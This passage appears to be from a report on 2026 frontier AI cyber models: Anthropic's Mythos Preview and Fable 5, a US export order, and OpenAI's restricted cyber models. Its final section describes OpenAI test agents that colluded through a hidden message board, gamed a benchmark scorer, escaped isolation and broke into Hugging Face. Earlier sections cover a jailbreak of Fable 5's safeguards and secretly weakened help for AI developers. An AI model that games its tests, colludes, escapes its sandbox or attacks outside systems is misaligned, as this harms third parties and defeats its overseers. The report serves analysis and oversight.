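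Other evidence suggests that the 120% figure overstates what Mythos Preview itself added. Chinese companies could not use Anthropic's public models either, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from February onwards, the estimate for Mythos Preview fell to about 63%. This estimate is also uncertain, because the launch partners began using Mythos Preview in March, and his calculation attributes that month's effect to Opus 4.6 alone.

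Glasswing members' own staff found about 4 flaws a month per firm before the launch and 32 after, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that the model helped. But reports from outsiders contributed more to the total increase, rising from about 18 a month per firm to 54. Some outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing members, but most independent researchers had only public tools, which suggests that those tools, or more interest in searching for flaws, explain part of the rise.

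Anthropic's choice of partners limits the conclusions further. They include some of the world's largest software makers, which have enormous amounts of code to search and security departments able to use the model. They also got free credits and much public attention. Mosk's method controls for fixed differences between firms, but it cannot separate the model's effect from the effects of everything else that came with membership, or show that an average company would benefit as much.

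He also compares firms that had Mythos Preview with firms that did not. Testing whether staged release works would instead require comparing it with what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers as well as defenders. No study of Glasswing can observe that outcome.

### Researchers who moved elsewhere

Many large companies pay outsiders a bounty for each flaw they report, and Glasswing made those outsiders compete with staff who had a better tool. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who were credited with at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on members' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software than researchers who had not worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many in software from other companies outside China, and were just as likely to remain active.

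If this is right, some of the benefit reached companies without the model, because skilled people turned to code that the model had not searched. But the effect is small, with a fall of about one flaw every two years for researchers who had worked mostly on members' software. Their reports had already been falling slowly during 2025, so the launch may not explain the whole decline. Members did not run short of outside help, since newcomers with no credits in 2024 sent in most of the additional reports.

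### Fewer attacks, or more flaws to count?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the members' newly disclosed flaws within a month. Mosk found that after the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change significantly.

An example with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Suppose companies disclose 1,000 flaws in a year and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%. The next year, the companies have a better search tool and disclose 2,800 flaws, and attackers again exploit 14. The share falls by 0.9 points to 0.5% only because the companies disclosed more flaws. Mosk calls this dilution and attributes his own result to it.

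The two results also come from different comparisons.

| Result for Glasswing firms | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | up about 120% (to September) | up about 40% (to May) |
| Share exploited within one month | down 0.9 points from 1.4% | down 0.6 points, not statistically significant |
| Share exploited within three months | down 0.8 points, not statistically significant | down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
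| Share already exploited when disclosed | down 0.8 points from 1.2% | down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Number exploited within three months | too few cases for a reliable estimate | no significant change |

Exploited flaws are rare, and security firms often take months to notice attacks on Chinese products. In the main study period, only eight flaws in Chinese products count as exploited within three months of disclosure, compared with 59 in the members' products. Mosk therefore calls the decline in the share suggestive. His figures for the number exploited rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall.

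The probability that a flaw disclosed by a member was a zero-day, meaning that attackers were already using it when the company disclosed it, fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and 60% relative to the other group. This seems at first to show that defenders were getting ahead of attackers.

But companies usually learn of a zero-day because someone notices an attack, whereas a model that searches code mostly finds flaws nobody has used. Adding thousands of unused flaws to the list makes zero-days a smaller share of it, even if attackers have just as many. A fall in the number of zero-days would be better evidence that defenders found flaws before attackers did, but Mosk found no fall. He says the number might still drop, because attackers had probably prepared most of the April to September zero-days before the launch. The members together disclose only about four zero-days a month,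 so even a large fall would take time to detect.

The zero-day result is somewhat reassuring about a danger of the programme itself. Attackers can learn from each patch where to look, so releasing many patches in a short time could have led to many attacks on people who were slow to install them. Mosk saw no sign of this in the first months. But the number of members' flaws with published exploit code rose by about two thirds, so attackers had more material available than they seem to have used.

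Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, gave partly similar evidence on the podcast Open Source Security (2026). He said there were far more published flaws, but the number being exploited was not increasing from year to year. His evidence is not fully independent of Mosk's, because Mosk used VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws.

Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is about the same rate as for all flaws. If attackers are as likely to exploit AI-found flaws as any others, finding more of them should eventually lead to more attacks. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, so it is too early to choose between Garrity's figure and the lower one that Mosk's results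 suggest.

### Why so few of the flaws are fixed

Garrity's figures on repairs seem to contradict Mosk's finding that repairs were as fast as before. By September, companies and volunteers had received reports of only about 10% of the flaws the model had found, and had fixed less than 1%, according to ThreatCluster's *Claude Mythos Unleashes Vulnerability Discovery Bottleneck*, a digest of an article in the magazine Dark Reading.

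Mosk and Garrity were counting different things. Mosk's evidence comes mainly from large companies' own products, and companies normally publish a flaw only when the fix is ready. If a company finds 100 flaws, repairs 40 and publishes those 40, his data contain 40 flaws and 40 repairs. Garrity starts from the more than 23,000 possible flaws that the model reported in Anthropic's search of open-source software, most of which nobody had yet checked. Garrity's percentage would be low even if maintainers repaired every flaw on the day they heard of it, because they had not heard of most of them.

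Open-source maintainers have been slow to patch the flaws reported to them. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 that it had not yet reported. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

Businesses using Claude Security, Anthropic's commercial scanner, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model. Anthropic attributes this speed to the businesses repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The businesses' flaws may also have been easier to fix, since the figure covers all levels of severity.

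The large companies probably have a backlog too. Anthropic said in May that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 firms. Some of the 10,000 were in other members' software and some may have been false alarms, but the difference is large enough that Mosk suggests repairing flaws is now harder than finding them.

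The flaws found through Glasswing are difficult to trace in public records. Infosecurity Magazine reports that only 126 of Anthropic's findings had become published CVEs by the time of Garrity's report on the first half of 2026, and that attackers had exploited one of them. Many of the rest were still waiting for a patch. Others may be in the CVE register without any mention of Anthropic, since fewer than half of its entries credit a finder. The 126 is therefore a minimum and is compatible with Epoch AI's much larger totals.

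Repairs have sped up since Garrity's September figures. Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and that maintainers had patched at least 629, up from 97 in May. About one in eight of the reported flaws now has a known fix, and more may have been fixed, because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it.

### How long the head start lasted

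Defenders get a head start because they have more to do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest as a race in which a defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it and distribute it, while an attacker must find the flaw, write an exploit and use it. In this race, each side attempts one step per round, and a better AI model raises that side's chance of completing the steps that need skill.

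Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt at one of these steps takes one round and succeeds half the time, so each step takes two rounds on average. Distributing a patch or launching an attack takes one more round. The attacker then strikes after 5 rounds on average, and the defender distributes the patch after 7. If both get a better model that succeeds 80% of the time, the averages fall to 3.5 and 4.75, and the attacker is still ahead. If only the defender gets it, the patch comes out after 4.75 rounds on average and the attack after 5.

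The example explains why the difference between the two sides can matter more than how good the model is, but it does not show that Glasswing worked. Landolt and colleagues conclude that early access for defenders is the best policy, but they relied on a panel of language models to estimate the models' abilities instead of measuring them. They also treat delay as a cost that the developer weighs against the public benefit. Critics of Anthropic dispute this, saying that restricting a model can be profitable.

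On 2 June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. By that forecast, the members' advantage would end between December 2026 and June 2027, 8 to 14 months after the launch.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after the announcement, and it matched Mythos Preview on several tests, so by that measure the defenders' advantage ended quickly. Epoch AI notes that some people cite this, and the absence of any catastrophe afterwards, as reasons to doubt the original warning. However, GPT-5.5 was clearly weaker at writing difficult exploits, and OpenAI restricted the riskiest uses of the public version. An attacker who got past those restrictions would still have had the weaker tool.

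Open-weight models are a better measure of when the advantage ends, because nobody can monitor their users or withdraw access. According to Mosk, AISI found that the leading Chinese open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag holds for Mythos Preview, an equivalent open model would appear between August and November 2026.

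That is probably too soon, because Mythos Preview was further ahead than an ordinary new model. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, scored 21.4 on CAISI's version of ExploitBench, against 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. Adding those months to AISI's lag gives 11 to 14 months, or March to June 2027, which falls within Anthropic's forecast. The calculation is rough, since Epoch AI's own range of 3 to 13 months would put the date anywhere from November 2026 to the end of 2027.

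A head start of that length is probably useful to the large software makers. Within months, they were disclosing serious flaws at more than twice their previous rate, with no sign that repairs had slowed, and most people use their products.

Open-source maintainers need much longer. On 2 November, about 4,460 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them had no known fix. Repairing those would take almost four years at the average pace since May, or about 19 months, until the middle of 2028, at the faster pace since September. Anthropic is also still sending new reports. Some of the reports will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, and maintainers may get faster as they use AI to write patches. Even so, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview is likely to arrive while many of these flaws remain, and anyone who downloads it could use it to find them in the same public code.

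Users also have to install a patch once it is finished. Mosk could observe when software makers released fixes but not when anyone installed them, and hospitals and small firms often install updates late. Their head start begins only when the patch comes out, and it may be much shorter than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

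## Claude Fable 5 and the US government's order of June 2026

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, then two months later, on 9 June 2026, offered a model of the same class to the public. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic withdrew it from all customers until 1 July.

### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with safeguard classifiers, and offered Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. That was less than half the price of Mythos Preview but twice that of Claude Opus 4.8, which had been the most capable model Anthropic sold to the public.

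If a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic designed the cyber classifiers to cover exploits and the other stages of an attack, such as surveying a network and moving from one machine to the next. The company also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests.

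A defender looking for flaws sends much the same requests as an attacker, so the classifiers block both. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, in case a few are disguised attacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and acknowledges that it was much larger than in any earlier launch. The biology classifier was similarly broad. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch sent a user to the weaker model.

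Anthropic's early data showed no switch to the weaker model in more than 95% of sessions, but the rate of switching could be much higher for security researchers. Suppose that 3 of every 100 sessions are security work, and that the classifiers interrupt all three and one of the other 97. Every security session would then end up with the weaker model, although the overall rate would be only 4%.

Those researchers could still use Opus 4.8. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that without Fable 5, users would have had Opus 4.8 for every request, not Mythos. This is a good answer to the claim that the launch left researchers worse off, but it does not help a researcher outside Glasswing who needs the stronger tool. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, acknowledged in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*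 (2026) that some legitimate security work would go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic planned to offer Mythos 5 to additional vetted users through a trusted-access programme, but she gave no clear timeline.

At launch, Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5 less helpful to people building advanced AI models and did not tell them, a restriction that had little to do with cyberattacks. Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, a review in the newsletter The Batch. Anthropic backed down the next evening, and these users now also get a notice if the weaker model takes over. The review compares the remaining restriction to Microsoft forbidding developers to build competing programs on Windows. Fable 5 also blocks distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on its answers. These two limits protect Anthropic's business more directly than the cyber classifiers do, although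 the company argues that distillation could spread similar capabilities without safeguards.

### Better safeguards or an overstated warning?

Stan (2026) writes in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* that Anthropic withheld its most powerful model and then "released that model anyway". The New Statesman had made the same complaint about GPT-2. But OpenAI eventually published all of GPT-2, whereas the public still did not get Mythos 5's hacking abilities, provided the classifiers worked. Anthropic now trusted its classifiers to restrict access to those abilities, as a list of approved customers had done before, so the release does not show that the company exaggerated in April.

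Anthropic said it was widening access because the safeguards had improved, a condition it had set in April. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and found none. Fable 5 also complied with none of the harmful cyber requests sent by another outside partner, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, Britain's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually.

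These results suggest that Fable 5 was harder to misuse than earlier models. They do not show how much of the improvement came from better detection, because a classifier also stops more attacks if it blocks more of everything. Anthropic chose broad blocking partly to save time. It wrote in a later post about the biology safeguards that waiting to make much more progress on them before release would have delayed public access by weeks or months.

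Critics suspect a commercial reason for the hurried launch. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, points out that it came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. *Behold Mythos!* mentions observers who see the emphasis on danger as an attempt to convince the market that Anthropic has the most powerful technology, though it describes the two-version release as reasonable. The timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive, since a company about to sell shares also has a lot to lose if criminals misuse its new model.

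A more serious objection is that defenders had only a short head start. By late May, maintainers were known to have patched few of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. If the danger was as great as Anthropic had said in April, two months was not enough for open-source defenders, and their safety now depended on how well the classifiers worked.

### The order of 12 June

Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, tested Fable 5 after the launch. Its researchers got past the safeguards and had the model identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then brought up the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The Decoder, citing Axios, reports that at least five other companies contacted senior officials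 that evening or the next morning.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. The written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes began then instead. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

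The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, because American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

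According to a Bloomberg report that NewsTimes (2026) republished, Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary and cited only laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, who in 2025 had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, later gave an explanation on X. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", in a remark quoted by IAPP.

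A ban on foreigners was an odd remedy for a jailbreak, which an American criminal could use just as easily. Officials probably chose export law because it let one department act within hours. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a question from abroad.

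### How serious was the flaw?

That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known. The company did not think that a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk.

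Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. But security specialists outside the company supported its view. Dozens of security executives signed a letter, organised by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, that called the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, said in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) that taking the models offline hurt defenders as well as attackers, and that the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it fix the problem. Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

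The government may have known more than it published. According to the news digest The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5*, Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence they had. That suspicion would explain the urgency, but it would not make the jailbreak more harmful if the group could get the same help from other models.

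It is also unclear how far Anthropic refused to cooperate. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the problem, while Sacks says Anthropic had the chance to fix the model. The company spent part of the next two and a half weeks training a new classifier, so it probably could have agreed only to withdraw the model on the day.

The government's motives were harder to judge because the Department of War had cut ties with Anthropic in March after a dispute over military use of Claude. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, presented the June order as further proof that the department had been right to do so. Tom's Hardware reported that Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, which makes a grudge against Anthropic a less likely explanation.

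### How access returned

| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Everyone | Organisations that had Mythos Preview |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on an approved list |
| 1 July | Everyone | Approved US organisations, with more partners to follow |

In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 on 26 June for listed organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees could use it again too. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, but its main protection is the choice of users, and a jailbreak matters little when those users already have permission to do what it unlocks.

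On 30 June Lutnick announced that he had withdrawn the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that he cited an evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong users. By then Anthropic had a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless programming requests more often, so the fix inconvenienced ordinary users, although Anthropic considered the weakness minor.

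Anthropic reports that US government researchers at CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that was true of the old ones, the case for the order looks weak. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments that include giving the government earlier access to models and safeguards before release, notifying it quickly of serious jailbreaks, and providing staff and computing for joint research.

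### What the order means for the capture charge

The June order burdened Anthropic, the company that had issued the loudest warnings. Anthropic could not sell its best model for nearly three weeks, while GPT-5.5 stayed on the market, and prospective investors learned that a letter from the government could shut down its main product overnight. This does not fit a simple account of regulatory capture, in which a company frightens officials and gets a rule that burdens its competitors.

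Companies other than Anthropic did influence the order. Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sold competing models, and two analysts quoted by Roytburg suspected that it would not much mind if Anthropic had a setback. Yet Amazon also stood to lose money, it reportedly went to Anthropic first, and there is no public evidence that Jassy asked for a ban. The case for calling the order regulatory capture is stronger against Amazon than against Anthropic, but it is still weak.

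The order does not rule out that Anthropic sought favourable rules, because a company can try to influence the government and still get a result it did not want. Anthropic says it worked closely with several agencies for ten weeks as they developed the approach behind the 2 June presidential order on AI security. After the export controls, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work an attack would take, and how easily others could obtain the technique.

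Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first of these if Anthropic's tests are right. This suits Anthropic, though it is sensible to measure marginal risk. Anthropic also wants regulation to make such rules binding on all frontier developers equally. Officials would then judge large companies by a standard those companies had helped write. That deserves suspicion, but in June the standard was only a voluntary proposal.

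Some critics think Anthropic brought the order on itself. Stan writes that no AI company has had its warnings turned against it so brutally. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Roytburg that anyone who builds something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest. This is plausible, because a jailbreak that exposed a few minor flaws would hardly have occupied cabinet members for a day if Anthropic had presented Mythos Preview as just a better programming assistant. But the June letter gives no reasons, so it can't confirm this.

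Anthropic's position was also awkward because it had called this class of model dangerous in April, then argued in June that a flaw in the model's safeguards did not matter. Both claims can be true if the dangerous abilities remained inaccessible, as Anthropic says they did. But Anthropic had given officials strong reason to treat a safeguard failure in such a model as an emergency, and there was no agreed way to show that this one was minor.

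The losses in June do not make the April warning more credible, because Anthropic presumably did not expect them at the time. The losses may make later warnings more informative, because developers now know that officials may withdraw a model they describe as dangerous. That risk should deter insincere warnings, though it may also deter some honest ones.

Yann LeCun, who in 2025 had accused Anthropic of trying to get open models regulated away, condemned the order too. At the VivaTech trade fair in Paris he compared it to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). This is consistent with his earlier accusation, since someone can believe both that Anthropic exaggerates and that the government should not ban its models. He also criticised American developers for keeping their models closed and contrasted them with the Chinese companies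 that publish theirs. His remarks fit his long-standing opposition to limits on access and his new company's interest in open models. The order did not have the effect he had accused Anthropic of seeking, because it restricted two closed models and gave foreign customers a reason to prefer open ones.

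## OpenAI's restricted cyber models and the incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos Preview, but OpenAI had been warning about its own models since December 2025 and restricted several of them in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in was better evidence of what such models can do than test scores are.

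### The "High" and "Critical" levels

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the policy OpenAI uses to decide which models need extra protection. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Its purpose is to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical, a much higher threshold, if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity, without human help, in many critical systems that are hardened, meaning that their owners have taken extra measures to keep intruders out.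 It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when the user supplies only a general goal.

Under the framework, OpenAI must protect a High model against misuse before releasing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, because it could do serious damage before release. OpenAI must "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified the standard those safeguards must meet.

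The labels therefore impose a burden on OpenAI, which makes them more informative than a press release. But OpenAI decides when to apply them and which safeguards are sufficient, without needing any outsider's agreement. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the vetted-access models

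OpenAI began talking about the High level before any of its models had reached it. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI said in December that it would plan as though each new model could reach High.

OpenAI first treated a model that way on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High but could not rule it out. OpenAI had set thresholds on three tests: professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, attacks on web applications with known flaws, and a cyber range. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

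On two of the three tests, it was hardly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag exercises, and on the web applications the newer one scored 90% to the older one's 87%, a difference of about three attempts in 102. OpenAI also acknowledged that a model could pass all three tests without having High capability, partly because the cyber range lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target.

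Altman exaggerated slightly when he announced on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). The system card had said only that OpenAI couldn't rule this out. This gap gives the marketing charge some support, as a similar one in Anthropic's espionage report did.

On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security tasks and able to help users analyse programs without the source code. OpenAI offered it to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers through Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had started in February and was now expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who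 gets to defend themselves". The post does not mention Anthropic, but this is also the main objection to Project Glasswing.

GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels of access with a flaw that is already public. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for it. For vetted defenders, the model writes the exploit but won't try it on a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will also try it on a live system, for users OpenAI has checked more closely. OpenAI said GPT-5.5-Cyber was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not meant to be much more capable. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) put it roughly on par with Mythos.

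OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, while US export controls kept Anthropic's Mythos 5 off the market. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the new version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Neither OpenAI nor the White House explained why one company could expand its programme when the other could not.

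The advantage ended four days later, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and, at the government's request, gave it only to about 20 organisations that the government had approved. OpenAI said the restriction was temporary and that it did not want such control to become the norm, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

| From (2026) | Model | Who first got the least restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
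| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 | About 20 organisations with government approval |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | A small group of testers |

### Altman's accusation and OpenAI's own terms

Altman spoke about Anthropic and Mythos in a joint interview with his co-founder Greg Brockman on the podcast Core Memory, in the episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. The phrase "fear-based marketing" is a version of the charge that warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks serve the developers' commercial interests.

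Altman had an obvious interest in saying this, because he runs Anthropic's main competitor. He was also better informed than most of the other critics, since OpenAI was developing models of the same kind and released GPT-5.5 to the public in April. It is plausible that he sincerely thought Anthropic had overreacted.

But Altman has used frightening language himself. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post, written before Anthropic existed, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If warnings like these are marketing, OpenAI has used them too.

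In the spring, an individual researcher could apply to OpenAI for access and prove his identity, whereas Anthropic had chosen organisations for Glasswing and left independent researchers out. OpenAI wanted to replace case-by-case decisions with clear criteria and automated checks. This answers part of the gatekeeping charge, because a small security firm could qualify for a useful model without being an important partner.

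However, the two companies differed much less over their most permissive models. OpenAI decided to give GPT-5.5-Cyber first to defenders of critical infrastructure, and it began with a small group of testers for Astra. This was close to deciding centrally who should get access, which it had called inappropriate in April. Anthropic, meanwhile, moved towards a verification programme similar to OpenAI's. As their models improved, both companies came to offer a restricted version to the public and a less restricted one to vetted users.

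This makes Altman's accusation look inconsistent but doesn't refute it. Both companies may have had good reasons to restrict their models and still have enjoyed the publicity.

### Why OpenAI called Astra Critical

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, met the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did. Astra was the first OpenAI model to be labelled Critical.

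Astra earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test on which Mythos Preview had fully exploited 18 of 41 flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, which would have made the score meaningless, so it assembled 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in the same browser engine. Astra exploited them far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the previous series, and with much less computing. During this test it also found and used two zero-days, which OpenAI was reporting to the maintainers.

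In a separate assessment with human experts, Astra attacked a hardened browser. It found new flaws and combined them into an attack. When the browser opened a file, the attack escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. This is a significant advance on the browser tests of Mythos Preview described earlier, because those ran without the sandbox. Astra also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

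All of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The definition requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, but the published examples cover only one browser and one operating system, neither of which OpenAI named. The company may have had more evidence than it published. Outsiders will be able to confirm the individual flaws if OpenAI identifies them after the repairs, but two examples are too few to verify a claim about many systems.

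OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but limited its strongest cyber functions to the testers. It planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate classifiers had to stop the rest. The company warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. Like Anthropic with Fable 5, OpenAI accepted a worse product for ordinary customers so that it could sell the model at all.

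### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. None of the agents used Astra. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test described earlier, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

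OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. On 8 July one agent, which had concluded that it could not solve its task legitimately, left a message where the others could read it. Others replied, and within about four hours they had a general way to cheat. They also found a way onto the internet. From 7 to 13 July about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

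OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging system. They had also broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud service. Afterwards they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained control of a research cluster.

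Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected it to the intrusion the next day, and the company announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

The agents gained nothing from the attack. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, but OpenAI's version did not check for this. The most common reason for joining the attack in their logged reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical".

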